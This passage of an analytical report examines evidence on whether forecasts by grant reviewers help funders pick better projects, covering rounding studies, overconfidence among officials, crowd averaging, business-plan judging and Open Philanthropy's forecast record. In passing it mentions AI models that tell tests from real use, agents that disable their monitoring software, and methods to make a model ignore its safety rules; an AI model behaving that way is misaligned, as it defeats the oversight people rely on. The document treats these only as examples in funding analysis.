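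Coarse categories also lose more of the value of reviewers' estimates when the funder wants only the best project. Suppose a funder picks one of ten proposals, and the reviewers' estimates follow a bell curve. The reviewers report only which of several equally common categories each proposal falls into, and the funder picks at random from the highest non-empty category. Using the exact estimates would give the funder an expected gain over picking any proposal at random. Seven categories preserve 91% of that gain, three preserve 70%, and two, such as "promising" and "not promising", preserve 52%.

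The researchers also looked for the smallest number of categories into which each person's forecasts could be rounded without detectably worsening their scores. The average was 11.3 for superforecasters, and the researchers' regression implies a little under four for a typical forecaster outside that group. Training and teamwork predicted a higher number, but education, numeracy and cognitive style did not, so a funder doesn't need to hire mathematicians to get useful percentages.

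The study's calculation assumes that a reader takes each word to mean the midpoint of its category. Real readers disagree about what such words mean, as Kennedy and his generals did, so vague language may do more harm than calculated. But everyone in the study thought in percentages, and rounding their forecasts afterwards doesn't test whether they would have judged better if they had used words from the start.

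### Stating resilience instead of rounding

People often round their estimates to avoid seeming too precise. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis (2020) argues that they should instead give the exact figure and say how far they expect it to move, which Lewis calls the estimate's resilience. For example, they might say "37%, with a standard error of about 10 points", or "12%, but another five hours of work would probably shift it by 6 points". If the chance of a famine is 12% and an analyst rounds it to 10%, every later calculation that uses the rounded figure starts from a number that is one sixth too low.

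Lewis uses the rounding results to argue that fine distinctions help ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. Rounding ordinary forecasters' estimates into seven categories made them less accurate on average. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points did no detectable harm, but Lewis thinks the most likely explanation is that the loss was too small to detect, since discarding some of the information in an estimate should not improve it.

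This is mostly right, though the data from Friedman and colleagues contain a small exception. For forecasters as a whole, rounding forecasts in the top and bottom categories made the average score 3.4% worse but the median score 0.5% better. Overconfident forecasters may say 2% when they should say 7%, so rounding can work as crude shrinkage. A funder could get the same benefit by shrinking the estimates directly, which would preserve their ranking.

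A reviewer who states how resilient an estimate is also gives the funder the error size needed for shrinkage. If the reviewer only calls two projects "unlikely" to succeed, the funder can't tell which judgement is a wild guess and which is well founded.

Listeners may still hear "12.4%" as a sign of expertise, whatever comes after it. Reviewers may also misjudge how resilient their estimates are. The rounding study tested only percentages, and someone who is overconfident about an outcome could easily be overconfident that further research would barely change their mind.

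### Reading numbers and producing them

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments on two common worries about expressing probabilities as numbers. One is that numbers look so scientific that decision makers act on them too readily. The other is that people who naturally think in words make avoidable errors when they have to give percentages. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance, and surveyed 407 national security professionals, mostly military officers, and 3,017 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

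To test the worry about decision makers, researchers had participants read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Participants randomly received the probabilities in words or in numbers. In one version of the hostage story, those given words read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to rescue them alive. Those given numbers read that these chances were 65% and 80%. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported the mission and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

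Numbers made people more cautious. They lowered support among the online participants by 0.45 points on average. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage story, average support fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the other 208 officials, who read all three stories, support fell by only 0.10 points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.49). The only clear drop in this group was 0.92 points, for the same version of the hostage story that the 199 officials read.

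So the experiment doesn't support the idea that numbers encourage rash action, at least among people reading short summaries. Precision itself may not be what made them cautious, because the numbers may have implied worse odds than the words. The researchers gave the chance of harming civilians as "unlikely" or as 35%, the middle of the range for that word. A review by Mosteller and Youtz, which they use elsewhere in the paper to check their scoring, found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, "likely" 69% and "very likely" 85%. Someone who read the words this way would put the chance of a successful rescue at 59%, while someone given the numbers would get 52%. Participants given words did see all seven terms in order, which may have narrowed the gap.

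The experiment also had no correct answer, so it can't show that the cautious people decided better. Caution is useful to a funder who is about to back a project because "a fair chance" sounded encouraging, but it could hurt a funder who makes many small bets hoping that a few will turn out extremely well.

The researchers tested the worry about producing numbers by asking 208 officials and 1,561 online participants to judge 35 statements. Thirty concerned facts, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and five were forecasts. Half the participants, chosen at random, gave percentages, and the others chose among seven verbal terms. The researchers converted all the answers to a common scale so that neither group could gain from being more precise.

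People who gave numbers had worse Brier scores than those who used words, by 14% among officials and 11% among online participants. The size of the gap depends on which probabilities are assigned to the words. It fell to 6% and 4% when the researchers used the Mosteller and Youtz readings, but remained statistically significant in both groups.

The cause seems to be overconfidence. Officials who gave percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, while those who used words chose ones equivalent to 19 points away. Among online participants, the averages were 29 and 22 points. Someone who is nearly certain may start at 100% and come down only to 95%, while someone using words may express the same slight doubt as "very likely", which stands for a much lower probability.

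Most of the harm came from the lowest-scoring participants. Leaving out the worst-scoring quarter reduced the gap to 5% among officials and 3% among online participants, and there was no significant gap among people who scored above the median. But this comparison sorts people by their scores, which using numbers had made worse. Some people who would have scored well with words probably fell into the lower half because they had to use numbers, which would make the gap among high scorers look smaller than it was.

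Together with the rounding results, this suggests that the best format depends on who is judging. Rounding to seven categories reduced the accuracy of untrained people working alone by only about 0.5%, while asking the participants here for percentages rather than words reduced theirs by roughly 4% to 14%. An untrained reviewer might therefore do better with a good set of words. A superforecaster would lose much more from rounding, and there is no sign here that using words would help them much.

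### Overconfidence in both formats

A much larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), gives a better idea of how overconfident such officials are. It covers 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries. The officials were students at four defence colleges, surveyed between 2015 and 2023, and nearly everyone asked took part. The questions were again mostly about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

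When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Friedman calculates that 96% would have improved their scores by being less certain about every judgement. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were also overconfident, but much less so. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time.

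Statements to which the officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, compared with a little under 60% for those they gave a 90% chance. Forecasts this overconfident could still help a funder rank grants, because the statements rated more likely were true more often.

Friedman also found a bias towards saying that things are true. For example, some officials estimated the chance that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. The average answers to such pairs should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. The bias appeared on 244 of the questions.

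In four rounds of the survey, Friedman randomly assigned some officials to answer in words instead of numbers. These officials were also overconfident, and statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Friedman concludes that the format did not meaningfully affect the main findings, which at first seems to contradict the 2017 experiment.

The results are compatible, because people can be overconfident in both formats but more so in one. In the survey's list of terms, "almost certain" covered probabilities from 86% to 100%. If we take the midpoint of 93%, officials using that term were about 25 points too confident. When officials gave statements a 95% chance, the statements were true 62% of the time, so they were 33 points too confident. The difference is larger at the other end of the scale, where statements with a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time, against 32%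 for those given a 10% chance. This comparison is rough, since the percentages came from more rounds of the survey than the words. The two studies probably also share some data, because both surveyed students at the US National War College in 2015. People seem somewhat less overconfident when they use words, but a funder who switched to words would still face most of the overconfidence and would find it harder to measure.

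Friedman also tested brief calibration training. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading a page that explained, with a graph of the results, that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, about 6% better than the 0.291 of the 643 officials who didn't see the page, but still worse than if they had always answered 50%.

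About 91% of the improvement came from expressing less certainty. This kind of training would therefore help a funder who compares forecasts with a fixed threshold, but would do little for one who only ranks proposals. Each official took a single survey, so Friedman couldn't test whether the effect lasted.

### Training, teams and aggregation

The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence on how long such gains last. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none, and to work alone or in teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the early results. The training, which took at most an hour, taught people to start from base rates, average independent evidence, update on new information and watch for common biases.

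Among people working alone, training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in four successive yearly tournaments. Each tournament lasted about nine months, and the trained forecasters were still ahead at the end. Because the project revised the training from year to year, these results can't show how long the benefit of a single hour of training would last beyond one tournament. The analysis also left out people who answered too few questions, so it applies only to those who kept forecasting.

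In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that used comparison classes, which show how often similar events happened in the past, were more accurate than others. The political science part of the training showed no such benefit. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so this is only a correlation, but a grantmaker could easily copy the technique. Before estimating whether a two-person team will publish a test on time, the grantmaker can look up how often similar teams did.

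Teamwork also helped, with teams performing about 10% better than individuals, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. Tetlock (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over the first two years. Training and teamwork were among the main predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Team members shared information and discussed their reasons, as many grant committees already do.

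The best forecasters also stayed accurate from year to year. Each year, the project moved its top performers into elite teams of superforecasters. If luck had put them at the top, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reports that this did not happen in either of two successive years. The project didn't choose these people at random, and it gave them excellent teammates, so their continued success reflects some mixture of ability and working conditions. Still, the result shows that past accuracy can identify people worth listening to, provided there are enough scored forecasts.

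The project also gained accuracy by combining forecasts carefully. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit training, teams, superforecasters and better algorithms with beating the simple average of the crowd. The winning method gave more weight to people with better records and then "extremised" the combined forecast, moving it further from 50%.

Extremising makes sense even when individuals are overconfident, because they know different things. Suppose three reviewers all begin at 50%, and each learns an independent fact that justifies moving to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew all three facts would multiply the odds and reach about 93%, but the average of the three forecasts is still 70%. If the reviewers had all relied on the same fact, 70% would be right. A grant committee whose members have read the same application is closer to the second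 case, so it should extremise little, if at all. A new funder also can't weight reviewers by their records until enough of their forecasts have resolved.

### From world politics to grants

Milestone forecasts are the partial estimates most like the questions in these studies. But volunteers in the rounding study forecast an average of 76 days before a question closed, while a grantmaker may have to forecast two or three years ahead. Rounding reduced accuracy by similar amounts at shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but none of its questions ran for several years.

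These experiments provide much less evidence about estimates of relative value and counterfactual effects. Nobody can score those estimates, so they can't be used to train the people who make them. Practice at forecasting milestones might make a grantmaker more careful about these larger judgements too, but none of the experiments tested this.

The officials in these studies answered 30 to 40 questions quickly, while a grantmaker may spend hours on one proposal and then discuss it with colleagues. That may reduce overconfidence, and a funder's own forecasting record is a better guide than these studies to how much remains. The bias towards saying "true" could be a particular problem for proposals, because applicants describe in detail how a project will succeed and rarely how it might fail. A funder can check for this bias by asking some reviewers for the chance that a team meets its milestone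 and others for the chance that it misses. If the two groups' average answers add up to well over 100%, the reviewers are too ready to agree with whichever outcome they are asked about, and the funder should discount their estimates before comparing them with a threshold.

None of these studies gave people a set of proposals and scored the ones they chose. The hostage stories came closest to a funding decision, but the researchers asked about only one plan in each story and had no way to tell which answers were right.

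## Tests of whether forecasters can pick the better project

Researchers can test how well people rank projects by comparing their predictions of which will do best with the later results. Such studies can show whether the picks beat chance, whether groups pick better than individuals, and whether people pick better with explicit numbers than by overall judgement. There is good evidence on the first two questions, but very little on the third.

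### Individuals and crowds

In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Nicholas Otis tested whether academics can tell which of two policies will work better. The 863 forecasters, mostly economics faculty and PhD students, made 9,295 forecasts about seven large randomised experiments. In one experiment, 52 experts predicted how much two measures would raise COVID-19 vaccination in Sweden. Paying people about $24 raised it by just over 4 percentage points, while giving them information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7 points, which could have been chance. Only 55% of the experts predicted that the payment would have the larger effect. But when Otis averaged the forecasts of randomly drawn groups of ten of these experts, 95% of the groups ranked the two measures correctly.

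Across 161 pairs of policies, individuals were right 65% of the time, groups of ten 82% and groups of thirty 86%. Averaging more forecasts doesn't always improve accuracy, because larger groups converge on the average belief of the whole pool, which may be wrong. Individuals' accuracy was close to chance on ways to encourage mask-wearing, but much higher when they compared psychotherapy with cash transfers in Kenya. The 161 pairs overlap and come from only seven experiments, so they provide less evidence than 161 independent pairs would.

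If forecasts and true values follow bell curves with a correlation of *r*, a forecaster ranks a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Being right 65% of the time therefore implies a correlation of about 0.45. If *n* equally good forecasters' estimates have a correlation of ρ with each other, the correlation of their average with the true values is

rₙ = r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

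This holds because averaging preserves the signal that forecasters share but shrinks the part unique to each forecast. A ρ of 0.23 fits the results for individuals and groups of thirty, and comes close for groups of ten. The last column shows the expected gain from picking the top project of ten, in standard deviations of value.

| Forecasters averaged | Correlation with true value | Pairs ranked correctly, by the formula | Measured by Otis | Gain from the best of 10 |
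|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 65% | 65% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 73% | | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 76% | | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 81% | 82% | 1.27 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 86% | 86% | 1.39 |

Going from one forecaster to five helps more than going from five to thirty. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* reports a similar pattern for growth and inflation forecasts, where five to ten forecasters provide most of the benefit.

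Combining the judgments of grant reviewers may help less, because they all read the same application. If ρ were 0.5, five reviewers together would rank 70% of pairs correctly, and adding more could not raise that above 72%. A funder in that position would gain more by adding a reviewer who thinks differently than by adding another similar one.

### Whom to ask

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academics to forecast the results of an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. The experiment had 18 conditions, such as a small payment per point or a donation to charity. The academics saw the results for three conditions and forecast the average score in the other 15. Their average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. An individual's forecasts were off by 169 points on average,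 compared with 114 for the average of five people, 99 for twenty and 93 for all 208.

On any one condition, about 37% of the academics beat the group's average, but they weren't the same people each time. The average was more accurate overall because it was rarely far off. The typical individual's ranking of the conditions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true order, and the group's ranking had a correlation of 0.83. The formula above again gives a ρ of about 0.23, though the match is probably partly a coincidence.

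Full professors were no more accurate than PhD students, and having published on a topic made no difference. Researchers with more citations were, if anything, slightly less accurate, though forecasters had expected highly cited academics to do better.

Laypeople predicted the scores less accurately than the academics but ranked the conditions just as well. Many of the online workers guessed too low for every condition, which doesn't affect a ranking. The online workers' average forecast had a correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.83 for the academics and 0.71 for the business students.

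I would be careful about concluding from this result that a funder can replace expert reviewers with cheaper ones, because few people can judge a proposal about monitoring AI agents, while anyone who has worked for money can imagine which incentives would make them press keys faster. The result is better evidence against giving one famous reviewer the deciding vote.

The scale on which forecasters answer can also change their estimates. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, asked 106 researchers and practitioners to predict the effects of development programmes. Some answered by moving a slider, and their average forecast was 0.12 standard deviations when the slider ran up to half a standard deviation in either direction, but 0.21 when it ran up to a full standard deviation. A funder that gave reviewers a wider scale for ambitious projects than for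 modest ones could therefore raise the ambitious projects' estimates through the scale alone.

### Picking among proposals that have passed a screen

Funders usually face a harder choice than the one in these experiments, because they have already removed the weakest applications. A Nigerian business plan competition called YouWiN! shows that judges may be able to add little after that. It attracted 23,844 applications, and a first screen selected 6,000 applicants for training. Judges then scored the 4,517 submitted business plans, typically spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. The 1,200 winners received almost $50,000 each on average.

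McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* compared the scores with the outcomes of more than 2,000 of the applicants three years later. Among those who didn't win, the scores did not predict whether the business was operating, how many people it employed, or its sales and profits. Among winners, higher scores went with slightly more employees, but this link weakened and was no longer statistically significant once McKenzie and Sansone controlled for grant size.

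The judges were local business experts who had received training, and their scores for the non-winners ranged from 2 to 73 out of 100. The firms' results also varied enormously, so there were large differences to predict. Simple statistical models based on characteristics such as age, gender and reasoning ability did better than the judges, but explained only about a tenth of the variation in non-winners' sales and profits. Machine learning with 566 possible predictors did not noticeably improve on them. The best models typically found only 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, whereas picking a tenth of the firms at random would find 10%.

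This result doesn't show whether the competition's first screen was useful, because the researchers had no business plan scores for the people it rejected. McKenzie and Sansone also cite a smaller study in Ghana in which judges' scores did have some predictive power. And the Nigerian judges were asked who would succeed, whereas a funder wants to know who would gain most from a grant.

Scientific peer review has a similar problem. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that grants with better review scores tended to produce more publications and citations. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 funded grants with scores in the best 20% and found that the scores predicted productivity poorly within that group. *Research Funding*, which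 argues for allocating grants partly by lottery, describes the scores' predictive power within that group as barely better than chance.

Both analyses can be right. Suppose scores and productivity follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3 across all applications. Among the best-scoring fifth, the correlation would be only about 0.15, because those applications have similar scores. Researchers can't easily check how well scores predict productivity among the rest, because most of those applications never get funding. In the data from *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, the NIH funded about 95% of applications in the best tenth but only 3% of those between the 35th and 40th percentiles.

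AI-safety funders are often in the same position. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers may have added a lot of value by cutting 581 applications to 91, and very little by choosing which 33 to fund. Publications and citations are also a weak proxy for what AI-safety funders care about.

### Predicting which AI research will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to the work that AI-safety funders support. Each question paired two ideas from AI papers, such as two methods for making a model ignore its safety rules, and asked which would win on more of a given set of benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP) judged 45 difficult pairs, with five people per pair.

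The majority of the five experts chose correctly on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about what guessing would produce. Picking the most accurate expert for each topic after the fact raised this only to 60%. A crowd can't help when its members have almost no relevant information or share the same misconception. Mathematical complexity often misled the experts on a subset of pairs where the more complex idea was the worse one.

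An AI system did better, getting 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%). Guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The researchers had trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search papers published before a cutoff date. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, its accuracy was 77%, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training. The trained model also got 21 of 33 right when comparing unpublished ideas with existing methods, but guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

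*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models can match or beat much larger ones after similar training. It does not establish whether they produce better shortlists. Benchmark results also measure only part of a project's value. A method for detecting deception could score highest on every benchmark and still be useless against a model that can distinguish tests from real use.

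Researchers have tested whether experts agree about AI-safety proposals, but not yet whether their judgments predict results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Before any discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Under the bell-curve conversion used above, this implies a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores. A funder relying on one such score should shrink it more than nine tenths of the way to the average. Real applications probably differ more than these proposals did, since the researchers compared several answers to the same question.

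Agreement rose to 68% after researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, counting only the preferences they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of two people from a different discussion, so the rise wasn't just due to partners persuading each other. Some of the original disagreement came from misreading a proposal. Agreement was an estimated 77% on the final set of 92 pairs of proposals, which included only pairs with a clear gap in scores. The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of those pairs. Nobody carried out the proposals to check those preferences, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could still be right.

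AI models do much better when they can learn from results as they go. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research tasks. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score.

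This is impressive, but a grantmaker doesn't get a score every few hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, that drop could be chance, and the experts could see their scores. The researchers also chose the problems, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

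### A proposal for reviewing grants with forecasts

None of the results so far show that numbers improve a reviewer's choices. Wu and Dworkin's *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, a 2023 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (a policy research organisation), would have reviewers put numbers on every part of the decision. Reviewers would estimate how likely each possible outcome of a project is with and without the grant, and how much that outcome would matter to science and to society.

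Reviewers rate impact from 1 to 10, and each extra point means twice the impact, so the scale can represent the rare project that matters far more than the rest. An outcome that scores 8 for science and 4 for society gets a combined score of 7.1 rather than 6 because the method averages the impacts instead of the scores.

Take the proposed test of whether AI agents disable their monitoring software. Suppose publishing it has an impact score of 5, which stands for 2⁵ = 32 units. If a leading company then adopts it, the total impact rises to a score of 8, or 256 units. The probabilities of these two milestones are 70% and 14%. The second milestone includes the value of the first, so the reviewer counts only what it adds:

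expected value with the grant = 0.70 × 32 + 0.14 × (256 − 32) = 53.8

If the probabilities without the grant are 20% and 10%, because another team might build something similar, the expected value without the grant is 28.8. The grant therefore adds 25 units, less than half of what the project seemed to be worth.

Wu and Dworkin use the same symbol for the 1–10 score and for the value that the funder multiplies by a probability, so a funder could multiply the scores by mistake. That would undo the doubling. A training course with a 95% chance of an outcome scoring 5 would then get 4.75 points and the monitoring test 3.9, although in actual units the test is ahead by 53.8 to 30.4. Their simplified formula for a project with two separate goals also contains a mistake. It subtracts the value of achieving both, so a project certain to achieve both would be worth nothing. The correct total is the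 sum of each goal's value times its probability.

The probability forecasts are later checked against what happened, and a panel of experts scores the impact of finished projects. Reviewers can then see whether they tend to overrate certain kinds of work. But, as with any estimate of a counterfactual effect, only one of the two probabilities can be tested, because the outcome is observed either with the project or without it.

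The federation set up a pilot with the forecasting platform Metaculus, using life-science proposals for non-profits that would each pursue one well-defined technical goal. Reviewers forecast two outcomes per proposal. They didn't estimate the chance of success without funding, because the organisers assumed it was close to zero. That assumption may be reasonable for work that neither universities nor companies want to do, but it would be a poor one in AI safety, where several funders often see the same application.

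### Numbers against overall judgement

The pilot collected only forecasts from reviewers, so it can't show whether they would have chosen worse without forecasting. The experiments by Otis and by DellaVigna and Pope have the same limitation, because everyone in them gave numbers. The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues only picked a winner, so nobody knows whether asking them for probabilities would have helped.

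Only the Nigerian competition tested different kinds of judgement by the same people against later results. Judges scored each plan on specific criteria and also gave a "capstone" score for their overall impression of its chances. The capstone score didn't predict success among winners or non-winners, and winners with higher capstone scores tended to have lower profits. Among non-winners, however, the score for the owner's ability to manage predicted all four outcomes, even after McKenzie and Sansone corrected for having tested many scores. Among winners, that score predicted none of them, but the score for job creation predicted employment.

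This is modest evidence for breaking a judgement into parts, but not for using probabilities, since all the scores were points on a scale. The comparison is somewhat unfair to overall judgement, because the capstone score was meant to capture promise that the other scores had missed.

Jaffe and Sherburn's work offers a further hint that writing down predictions could make research more efficient. They made one version of Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, and it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, although the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1 (no difference). It also thought for much longer and read more papers, so the predictions may not have contributed to any gain.

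A proper test would ask reviewers to rank proposals by overall judgement, then make forecasts and rank the proposals again. The test would have to be large. If the two rankings disagreed on a fifth of all pairs, and the forecasts were right in 60% of those disagreements, using forecasts would raise the share of pairs ranked correctly by four percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gain, researchers would need results for about 190 pairs on which the rankings disagreed, and so for nearly 1,000 independent pairs overall. No AI-safety funder makes that many grants in a year. Someone would also have to fund many of the projects that both rankings put near the bottom, so that the test didn't cover only the winners.

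## What grantmakers' own forecasts show

No funder has run a test that large, but two have recorded forecasts about their own grants for years and published some of the results. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has the larger record, which includes forecasts about grants on AI risk. GiveWell's record covers global health, where later data can also show whether a grant did roughly as much good as expected.

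### How Open Philanthropy scores its forecasts

An investigator at Open Philanthropy recommends a grant in an internal write-up, which has an optional section for predictions. Each prediction needs a probability, an event and a date. The form includes a suggestion to look through the write-up for hopes or worries that could become predictions. If the organisation approves the grant, the predictions go into a database. The investigator later marks each one true, false or not assessed, usually when considering whether to renew the grant.

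Prieto's talk *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022) gave the example of a prediction with a 40% chance that the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, would run a workshop on forecasting existential risk. He had marked the prediction true because he was speaking at the workshop.

Grant write-ups contain between three and eight predictions each, with similar numbers across focus areas. Larger grants tend to have more, and the average is about one prediction per $1 million granted. In an internal document that Prieto quotes, Muehlhauser gave several reasons for making predictions. One is that investigators easily forget what they expected of a grantee unless they write it down. Another is that a funder that can't measure its impact can at least check whether its predictions came true about as often as it said they would.

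By March 2022, investigators had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. They had marked 743 of these as true or false, and the mean Brier score was 0.217. Someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored about 0.21, but they answered different questions and could update their forecasts.

### Good calibration, low resolution

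The table groups the 743 forecasts by probability. A forecast on a boundary belongs to the lower group, so a forecast of exactly 90% is in the 80–90% row.

| Forecast | Number scored | Came true | Share true | Contribution to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% | 0.0095 |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% | 0.0043 |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% | 0.0057 |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% | 0.0011 |
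| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% | 0.0007 |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% | 0.0021 |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% | 0.0038 |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% | 0.0040 |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% | 0.0055 |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% | 0.0001 |

Prieto's talk splits the overall score into the three parts described earlier:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

Of the 743 events, 382 happened, or 51.4%, so the uncertainty is 0.514 × 0.486 = 0.250. The first row contributes (44/743) × (0.114 − 0.514)² = 0.0095 to the resolution, and the ten rows add up to 0.037.

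A calibration error of 0.004 means that the forecasts in a typical group were about six percentage points away from the share that came true. Removing that error would improve the score only from 0.217 to 0.213. Resolution had much more room to improve, since it could have been as high as 0.250. Just over half of the forecasts were above 40% and no higher than 70%, and they contributed less than a fifth of the resolution.

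Prieto's main criticism is that investigators were overconfident when they gave probabilities above 90%. Only eight forecasts were that high, and five came true. If each event had a 95% chance, three or more misses would occur only about 0.6% of the time, so bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the method Prieto used for his error bars gives a 90% interval of roughly 35% to 83% for the true frequency, which is too wide to determine how much such forecasts should be lowered.

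Some evidence suggests mild overconfidence elsewhere too. When Open Philanthropy posted the review on an online forum, a commenter pointed out that the small errors at both ends of the scale went in the same direction. In reply, Prieto fitted a line to the ten points of the calibration curve. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1, and the 95% interval for the fitted slope was 0.772 to 0.996. The fit probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because it gives the eight forecasts above 90% as much weight as the 151 between 40% and 50%.

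### What low resolution means for ranking grants

The forecasts contained useful information. Events that investigators thought more likely than not happened 68% of the time, and the others happened 35% of the time. In a randomly chosen pair of one event that happened and one that didn't, the event that happened had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, counting ties within a row as half.

But these forecasts concern very different events, and some of their resolution may come from knowing which kinds of event are easy. Suppose half of a funder's forecasts are about easy milestones, such as hiring an assistant, and 70% of those happen. The other half are about hard ones, such as changing a company's policy, and 30% of those happen. An investigator who knew nothing about the grantees could give 70% to every easy milestone and 30% to every hard one. The resolution would be 0.040 and the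 Brier score 0.210, slightly better than Open Philanthropy's.

That investigator's forecasts wouldn't help a funder choose between two teams that both want to hire an assistant. To find out whether forecasts can rank grants, a funder would have to ask the same question about many proposals and measure the resolution within that question. Open Philanthropy's data can't be used for this test because investigators wrote their own questions for each grant. They also logged forecasts only after a grant was approved, so the record contains almost nothing about rejected proposals.

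Even if all of the resolution reflected knowledge of the grantees, the forecasts might not help much with ranking. A resolution of 0.037 out of a possible 0.250 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 between forecast and outcome. If meeting the milestone has a correlation of 0.3 with the grant's true value, and the forecast is related to value only through the milestone, then the forecast has a correlation of about 0.12 with value (0.38 × 0.3). By the selection formula used earlier, picking the proposal with the highest forecast out of ten gains about 0.18 standard deviations of value. If the standard deviation is half the average value, the chosen grant is worth about 9% more than a random one.

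Doubling the resolution would raise that to only about 13%, because the milestone is still a weak proxy. If a $150,000 grant is worth its cost on average, the improvement would be worth about $5,600, enough to cover $560 of staff time on each of the ten proposals. It would be worth less to a funder whose reviewers already knew most of the information in the better forecasts.

Muehlhauser thinks resolution was low because most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes. People can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but to distinguish events that will happen from events that won't, they have to gather information about each one. This fits earlier evidence that brief calibration training mostly made officials less certain and did little to improve their rankings. Prieto was unsure whether spending longer on each forecast would be worthwhile, since investigators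 have many other responsibilities.

A forum commenter suggested another explanation, that investigators may choose to forecast the events they are most unsure about, and Prieto agreed that this was possible. If the available evidence leaves an event at 50%, even an excellent forecaster can't improve on that estimate. If the commenter is right, spending more time on the same questions would help less than Muehlhauser's explanation implies, and funders would do better to change the questions.

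### How much the scores can be trusted

Investigators usually score their own predictions, because they are the ones who talk to the grantee. Many of the predicted events are ambiguous enough that the score can depend on who assigns it. One prediction was that a project would identify "~100 geographically diverse advocates and groups". If the project had identified 85, the investigator could reasonably have marked the prediction as either true or false. Some predictions also concern the funder's own choices, such as an 80% chance of wanting to renew a grant, and the investigator who made the prediction may later help to make that choice.

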